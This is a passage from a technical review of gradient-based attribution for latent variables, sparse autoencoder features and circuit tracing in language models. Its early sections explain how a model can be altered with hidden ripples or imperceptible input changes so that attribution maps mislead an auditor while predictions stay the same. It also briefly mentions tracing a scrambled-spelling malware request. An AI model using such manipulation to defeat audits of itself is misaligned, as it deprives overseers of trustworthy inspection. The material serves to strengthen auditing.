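Integrated gradients were mostly unaffected because they depend on how the output changes between the reference and the text, and this change is nearly the same in both networks. But when Wang and colleagues also trained the original BERT classifier to have small gradients, the figure for integrated gradients on sentiment rose to 46.7%. They recommend using several methods that are as different from one another as possible.

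Changing the input can have a similar effect. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) describes imperceptible image changes that redirect the explanation maps of models based on CLIP, a network that matches images with text, without changing the predictions.

An encoder's KL gradient can be manipulated in the same way. Suppose that a latent mean is 2 and σ is 1, and we add 0.001 × sin(10,000e) to the mean, where e is one coordinate of a token's embedding. The KL term changes by at most about 0.002 nats, but its derivative changes by up to 2 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 20. This can raise a KL-gradient score by up to about 400, compared with token A's score of 1.0 in the earlier worked example. The posterior-shift score is also vulnerable, since it can rise by about 100. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) uses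 a sine wave in this way to show that the gradient of a classifier's loss can change greatly while the loss hardly changes.

With text, the manipulation can be exact, because only the embeddings of real tokens reach the encoder and its behaviour between them is unconstrained. Suppose each token's embedding is a different whole number e, and that μ = 0.5e and σ = 1. Adding sin(2πe) to μ leaves the posteriors, KL terms and reconstructions of every text unchanged, because the sine is zero at every whole number. But for the token at e = 4, the gradient of the KL term rises from 1 to about 13.6, and the KL-gradient score from 1 to about 184.

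The model's behavior on real text therefore does not determine the score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this kind of question identifiability and argues that neglecting it helps explain the field's false discoveries. Nothing in ordinary training encourages such ripples, and because the embeddings move during training, the encoder is probably fairly smooth around them. The danger is therefore greater for someone auditing someone else's model than for researchers who trained their own.

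### Gradients and implicit densities

Srinivas and Fleuret's main argument is that the gradient of a single class score could look like anything without changing the classifier's probabilities. Softmax computes these probabilities using only the differences between the scores f_i(x), so adding the same function g(x) to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds ∇g to every gradient. Yet the gradient maps from ordinary classifiers usually look sensible.

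They explain this by treating the classifier as an implicit density model, in which exp(f_i(x)) is, up to a constant, the probability density of images in class i. The gradient of f_i then points towards more typical members of the class, and it looks sensible when this density resembles the real one. To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They brought one version's density closer to the data's with score matching, which fits the gradient of a log-density, and pushed another's away with a reversed objective.

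They generated images by following each network's gradients and gave them to a separate classifier, which recognised 59% of the images from the ordinary network, 73% from the score-matched one and 16% from the reversed one. The score-matched network's gradients were also better at identifying unimportant pixels, even when the researchers removed those pixels from the ordinary network's inputs. Another network's gradients therefore explained the ordinary network's behaviour better than its own gradients did, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a gradient map describes one network's decision rule. But a network trained with a simple penalty on the size of its gradients did better still on the generated images, at 80%, so smoothness may matter as much as density.

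The softmax loophole does not apply to the KL term, because adding a function to every latent mean changes the posterior. The KL gradient is also not the gradient of a density. Two models can in principle give every text the same probability even if one has a collapsed posterior and the other stores the topic in z, but the KL-gradient scores are all zero only in the first. A weaker form of the problem remains, because a word may score highly when it is rare in the training data and pushes the posterior away from the prior, rather than because z represents its meaning.

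### The impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that integrated gradients can be useless for a common purpose. Their theorem applies to every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages an input's effect over many subsets of the other inputs. The baseline for completeness can be either a single reference input or a whole dataset, over which the output is averaged. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, an input's score depends only on its own function.

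The theorem assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood of the input being studied, and that the model class can combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks satisfy the second assumption.

Suppose someone must decide from the attribution alone which of two descriptions fits the model near the input, such as "rising" or "falling". Let sensitivity and specificity be the worst-case probabilities of deciding correctly when the first and second descriptions are true, respectively. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the two add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. They prove this by changing the model far from the input until both behaviours receive the same attribution.

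The KL term needs a separate argument, because it is never negative and so cannot take every shape that the second premise requires. The construction still works. An encoder with σ = 1 and μ = √(2F) has the KL term F for any non-negative function F of the embeddings. Take a token whose embedding is the number 1, with 0 as the reference, and three encoders with a KL term of 2 nats at the token and 0.5 nats at the reference:

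| KL term near the token | Integrated gradients | KL gradient | KL-gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises at a rate of 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Falls at a rate of 1 | 1.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Constant | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

Integrated gradients does not distinguish the three. The gradient does, although squaring it removes the difference between the first two.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a positive result for the plain gradient. For small enough changes to an input, it correctly shows whether the output is sensitive or nearly constant. The KL-gradient score keeps this advantage, because it is not complete and the impossibility theorem does not cover it. But the guarantee does not extend to larger changes, such as replacing a word. Integrated gradients is the better tool for measuring the effect of one particular replacement. If only one token differs from the reference, that token's integrated-gradients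 score equals the change in the KL term that the swap causes, which is 1.5 nats in the table.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested both kinds of method on changes of intermediate size. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image, and varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images. Like images, embeddings have many coordinates with no individual meaning, so the image results are probably the better guide for text encoders.

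The paper instead recommends running the model on many altered inputs. For ten inputs and a model whose output cannot change faster than its inputs do, about 20,000 runs detect a small sensitivity more than 90% of the time without false alarms. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for language models, avoids the theorem in another way, though avoiding the theorem does not make a method reliable. It only compares scores with each other, so it is neither complete nor linear, and adding a constant to all its scores has no effect.

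### Four controls for a latent-variable study

One control is to repeat the analysis with an untrained encoder that has random values in every layer, including the embeddings. The analysis should cover several random draws (*GeoXplain* used five) and compare ranks or the overlap of top-five lists. If days of the week leaned towards the piecewise variables as strongly in an untrained copy of the Twitter model as in the trained one, the claim that training had given those variables a role in encoding time would lose its support. Some overlap is harmless, as Yona and Greenfeld showed with digits, because a trained encoder can legitimately respond to the same words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, treats passing randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient.

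Retraining with different random seeds separates facts about the data from accidents of one training run. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that such accidents are unavoidable when inputs are strongly correlated. If two equally good models rely on "San" and "Francisco" in opposite orders, no single ranking of the two words is correct for both models. Latent dimensions can also swap places between runs, so the comparison should use whole groups of variables or the total KL term. If the piecewise variables encoded time words in five of ten runs and the Gaussian variables encoded them in the other five, the shape of the distribution would not explain which variables encode time words. If both types were equally likely to encode them in each run, all ten runs would agree only about 0.2% of the time.

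Comparing the chosen words with random words of similar frequency addresses both rarity and the choice of words. On Twitter, the 11 time words appeared about 1.8 times as often in the piecewise ranking as in the Gaussian one. A researcher could draw 1,000 random sets of 11 words with similar frequencies and typical positions, and compute the same ratio for each. If 200 of those sets reached 1.8, the time words' ratio would be unremarkable. The test is only fair if the researcher chose the time words before seeing the scores.

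The masking test described earlier is the only one of the four controls that would expose the sine wave in the exact example, because an untrained copy would not contain the wave and a fresh training run would probably not recreate it. The reading fails the test if changing the five highest-scoring words moves the posterior no further than changing five matched words from the same text. Low-scoring words need checking too, because if changing one moves the posterior a long way, z does depend on that word. Trying 20 substitutes for each word of a 94-word conversation takes 1,880 runs of the encoder and none of the decoder, which is practical for a sample of texts.

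## Latent features inside current language models

Most current language models have no sampled latent variables and no KL term, because they predict each token directly from the previous ones. But researchers can extract features, often called latents, from a model's internal activations and use gradients to find which input tokens influence them. A few recent models do sample latent variables, but their developers have mostly studied these variables with methods other than input gradients.

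### Sparse autoencoder features

A transformer represents each token position by an activation vector at every layer, and the individual entries of this vector seldom have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, called features, using only a few of them at a time:

x = Σ_i f_i(x) v_i + b + ε(x).

Here v_i is the direction of feature i, f_i(x) is its activation, b is a constant, and ε(x) is the autoencoder's reconstruction error. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained such autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a small language model, with 64 times as many features as the vector has entries. Training penalised both the reconstruction error and the sum of the activations, which kept most activations at zero. The error term still accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance.

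These features are latent because nobody labelled them, but they are deterministic. The encoder outputs one number per feature instead of a distribution, so there is no prior or KL term, and the natural scalar to differentiate is the feature's own activation. In practice, this is the pre-activation, the value before the encoder applies its threshold, because an inactive feature's activation has zero gradient. Differentiating one feature at a time avoids the problem with token B, whose effect vanished because the KL term gave its latent dimension no weight. However, each feature needs its own backward pass.

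The approach is older than sparse autoencoders. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) differentiated hidden activations with respect to the input embeddings and scaled the results so the tokens' shares added up to 1. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) extended the method to sparse features by differentiating back through the autoencoder's encoder and the language model to the token embeddings.

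### From tokens to features in circuit tracing

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method developed at Anthropic that makes token-to-feature attribution exactly linear. In each layer of a transformer, attention moves information between token positions, and a small network called an MLP processes each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, a running vector at each position.

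Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLPs' outputs. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. With this replacement, the 18-layer model's most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts.

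To study one prompt, they build a closer copy of the model:

- They fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from earlier ones, at their values in the original run.
- They fix the denominators that the model uses to normalise the residual stream.
- They add the transcoder's errors back as constants, so that every activation matches the original.

The only nonlinearity left is each feature's threshold. The direct effect of token s on feature t is then

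A = e_sᵀ J w_t,

where e_s is the token's embedding, w_t is the feature's encoder vector, and J is the Jacobian through the fixed attention and the residual stream. The vector J w_t is the gradient of the feature's pre-activation with respect to the embedding, so A is gradient times input. Because the function is linear here, the contributions of tokens, earlier features and errors add up exactly to the pre-activation.

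Suppose attention takes 0.9 of its input from "Jordan" and 0.1 from "Michael", and their embeddings would contribute 5 and 10 to the feature at full weight. Their direct effects are then 4.5 and 1. If an earlier feature adds 2, the pre-activation is 7.5.

A token can also affect a feature indirectly, through earlier features. To include these indirect effects, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every effect, scale the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1, and sum over all paths. Like a gradient norm, the result has no sign.

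One of their examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph connects "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter, and connects those features to others that promote "DAG". "National" has little influence, perhaps because it acts mainly by changing where the model attends.

### What interventions confirm

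Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing features in the original model. When they reversed the sign of the features for "Digital" or "Analytics", the features that promote "DA" became weaker, as the graph predicted. They also removed each feature in turn across 20 prompts and measured the change in later features. The Spearman correlation between the graph's influence scores and these changes was 0.72.

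The tests are less demanding than they look. Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention patterns fixed during the interventions too, so the tests can't detect errors that come from fixing them. They also point out that direct effects are almost guaranteed to be confirmed, since the graph and the intervention compute the same linear effect. Only the knock-on effects really test the graph's predictions. The interventions also change features, not words, so they support token-to-feature scores only indirectly. A more direct test would replace a word, rerun the whole model while letting attention change, and compare the feature's new activation with the prediction.

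The copy also becomes less accurate in layers further from the intervention. One layer after it, the changes in the copy and in the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. To change the output noticeably, the researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values instead of zero, which suggests that the features capture only part of the mechanism.

### The cost of fixing attention

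Ameisen and colleagues call the missing attention circuits a significant limitation. In the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph attributes the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but does not show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct.

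In the earlier formula for a single attention layer, holding the attention weights fixed removes the part of the gradient that comes from a token's effect on those weights. A token that affects the output only through the attention weights therefore gets a score of zero.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes the same trade-off for integrated gradients. Fixing the attention weights made the highlighted tokens look more plausible. But when the model predicted another "B" after "A B … A", the method highlighted only "B", although all three tokens play a role. A plausible map is therefore weak evidence that the attribution is complete.

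Ameisen and colleagues report other limits:

- **Errors:** The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku. Nobody can trace an error back to the tokens that caused it. For a request to write malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors.
- **Inactive features:** A graph shows only active features by default. If the name of a famous person suppresses a feature for "can't answer", that suppression is missing.
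- **Narrow features:** Haiku completed twelve different prompts with "during", but no single feature was active for all twelve.

The method is now easy to apply to other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for models with public weights, and the *circuit-tracer* package on PyPI computes the direct effect of every input token on every active feature.

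Some alternatives don't use gradients. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) compares a feature's encoder direction with token embeddings, using only the weights. Its framework also covers features that direct attention without matching any recognisable token.

In *DePass*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) split every hidden vector into one part per input token and pass the parts forward with attention and MLP activations fixed. To test this method, they gave language models false information along with a question, found the tokens that contributed most to an internal direction associated with untruthfulness, and masked those tokens. On one set of factual prompts, this raised Llama-2-7b's accuracy from 10% to 43%. An existing masking method reached 26%, and accuracy without the false information was 58%. *DePass* did better than the existing method in 10 of 12 comparisons.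 The direction came from a trained classifier, but the same test would work for a sparse autoencoder feature.

### From features to the output

Knowing which tokens activate a feature does not show whether the feature affects the model's answer. Marks and colleagues estimate that effect with a gradient on the output side. They take two prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a scalar m, such as the difference between the log-probabilities of "are" and "is". The estimated effect of giving a feature its activation from the second prompt is

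(∂m/∂f) × (f_second − f_first).

One backward pass gives these estimates for all features. They were accurate except in the earliest parts of the model, where they were too small, so Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients with ten steps instead. Fewer than 100 nodes in the resulting graph explained most of Pythia-70M's performance on subject–verb agreement, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half.

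They also used the features to repair a classifier that was meant to identify a person's profession but was trained on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person looked through the influential features and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. This raised accuracy on balanced data from 61.9% to 88.5%, and retraining raised it to 93.1%. The result is good evidence that the features were useful, although the repair depends on a person's judgement of what each feature means.

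The estimate is zero for any feature with the same activation in both prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies the method to a model with 425,984 features, of which only about 10,700 to 31,100 per example received a nonzero score.

GradSAE, the method in *Beyond Input Activations*, needs only one prompt. It multiplies each feature's activation by the derivative of the output with respect to that activation, which estimates the effect of setting the feature to zero, and averages the results over tokens to score the feature. The paper tested GradSAE on questions that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly. Removing the ten features with the highest scores reduced exact-match accuracy from 100% to 51.2%. Removing the ten most active features reduced it only to 91.8%, so how strongly a feature activates is a poor guide to how much it affects the output.

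Transferring features was much less successful. The researchers replaced the top ten features for one question with those for another question about the same passage. The model then gave the second question's answer 8.0% of the time with GradSAE and 4.6% with the most active features.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that activations and outputs observed on ordinary prompts generally cannot determine what an intervention will do, because the intervention may move the model in a direction not seen on those prompts. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the feature ranked first by a method that relies on such observations hardly changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403. Across four pairs of models and autoencoders, gradients correctly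 predicted the direction of a feature's effect in 91% to 97% of cases, while a linear fit to the activations did so in 17% to 35%.

Gradients are less reliable between features, because a small change can switch a feature on or off. Many sparse autoencoders keep only the k features with the highest scores. Suppose k = 2 and three features score 5, 3 and 2.9. If changing a word raises the third score to 3.1, the second feature's activation drops from 3 to 0 and the third's jumps from 0 to 3.1, even though the gradient of the third's activation was zero before the change.

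In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) found that removing one feature changed which features were selected in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. On one pair of autoencoders, a standard attribution graph's predictions had a median relative error of 0.739, where 1 is the error of predicting no change. Selecting the top k features again after applying the predicted changes reduced the error to 0.121. However, the corrected activations predicted the model's output on subject–verb agreement less accurately.

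### Language models with sampled latent variables

*The Free Transformer* (Fleuret, 2025) adds sampled latent variables to models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. At each token, the model draws 16 random bits and, in its middle layer, adds a vector that depends on them. During training, an encoder that receives the whole text sets the probability that each bit is 1, while under the prior both values are equally likely. The KL term has an exact formula. To prevent posterior collapse, Fleuret used the free-bits method described earlier, with a KL threshold for each token.

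To find out what the bits encode, Fleuret trained a small version on artificial sequences. Each had a block of eight identical letters at a random position in a line of underscores, with exclamation marks scattered as noise. Fleuret then generated several sequences from the same sampled bits and looked at what they had in common. The results depended on the threshold:

| Threshold per token | What the sequences shared |
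|---|---|
| 1/64 bit | Almost nothing |
| 1/8 bit | The position of the block |
| 1 bit | The position and the noise |
| 8 bits | The whole sequence, with incorrect output |

This method examines the decoder, and Fleuret did not use input gradients. For the large models, Fleuret reported benchmark scores, which do not show what the bits encode in ordinary text. For example, the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, increased from 59.2% to 62.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens.

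The KL-gradient score would be easy to compute for this model. If the encoder gives a bit the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᴸ) of being 1, the bit contributes

L p(1 − p) ∇L

to a token's gradient. The factor L p(1 − p) is zero when L = 0, about 0.22 when L = 1.5, and only 0.0005 when L = 10. A token that affects an evenly balanced bit would therefore score zero, like token B, although it moves the posterior. The posterior-shift score gives the same bit a weight of 0.25. As with other models trained with free bits, one would have to differentiate the KL term itself, since Fleuret reports that it soon fell below the threshold and stayed there.

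Two papers from 2026 continue the work on sampled latents. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* notes that most variational autoencoders built from pretrained transformers still use a Gaussian prior. The earlier Gaussian formulas would therefore apply to those that also have Gaussian posteriors. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* looks for a latent variable that represents an existing model's strategy, without retraining the model from scratch.

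*Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) replaces the MLP in a transformer layer with a block that samples Gaussian latent variables, and *Agentic Control in Variational Language Models* (2026) also puts sampled latents inside hidden layers. In both, the prior depends on the hidden state, so ranking inputs by the gradient of the KL term would be ambiguous in the same way as it is for Serban and colleagues' dialogue models. No study from 2026 seems to have produced such a ranking for a language model with sampled latents.
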